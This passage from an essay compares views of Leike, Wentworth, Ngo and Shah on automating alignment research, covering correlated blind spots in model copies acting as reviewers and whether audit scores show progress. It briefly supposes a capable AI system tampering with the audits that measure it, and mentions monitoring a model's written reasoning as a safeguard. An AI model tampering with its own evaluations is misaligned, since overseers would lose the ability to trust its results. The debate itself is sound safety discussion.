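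A reader's objection to the essay is harder to answer. Science corrects itself partly because different people make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a certain kind of flaw 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they could all miss it as much as 20 per cent of the time. Repeating an experiment doesn't help if every copy misreads the result in the same way. The reader adds that people can't simply check the model's judgement calls, because it makes dozens of them while writing a single program, even about which results to plot.

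### Which question is central

Leike and Wentworth both think the hard problem begins when people can no longer trust the feedback they train AI systems on, but they disagree about whether human researchers have to solve it. Leike's central question is how to make a human-level AI researcher trustworthy. Wentworth's is how to align a system far more capable than people, and he lists the hope that earlier AI systems will solve this among the excuses people make after flinching from the problem.

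Leike and Wentworth can therefore read the same result in opposite ways. When a model does better on an audit, Leike counts it as progress, because the automated researcher he wants to trust will be a close descendant of that model. Wentworth sees the audit as another gauge, accurate only while the system can't tamper with it.

Leike's plan works only if alignment researchers can recognise good alignment research when a model produces it. He assumes they can, because it is their own field. But if Wentworth is right that most of the field mistakes easy problems for important ones, researchers would approve automated work that makes the same mistake, and automation would produce much more of it. If Wentworth is wrong, and the experiments of the past few years are real progress, they are well placed to judge. Whether researchers can judge automated work therefore depends on whether the field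 is working on the right problems, and better audit scores can't settle that.

Richard Ngo holds a third view of what the question is. In the discussion of DeepMind's post, he distinguished engineering, which tries to make models safer by whatever works, from science, which tries to understand intelligence. He wants more science, and complained that some safety work does neither and serves mainly to persuade politicians. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that nearly all progress comes in small practical steps. He thinks measures such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps without anyone knowing beforehand that they would. Ngo wants people to be able to know that a method will work before they rely on it. How much that matters depends on whether people will get only one critical try or will be able to correct their mistakes.
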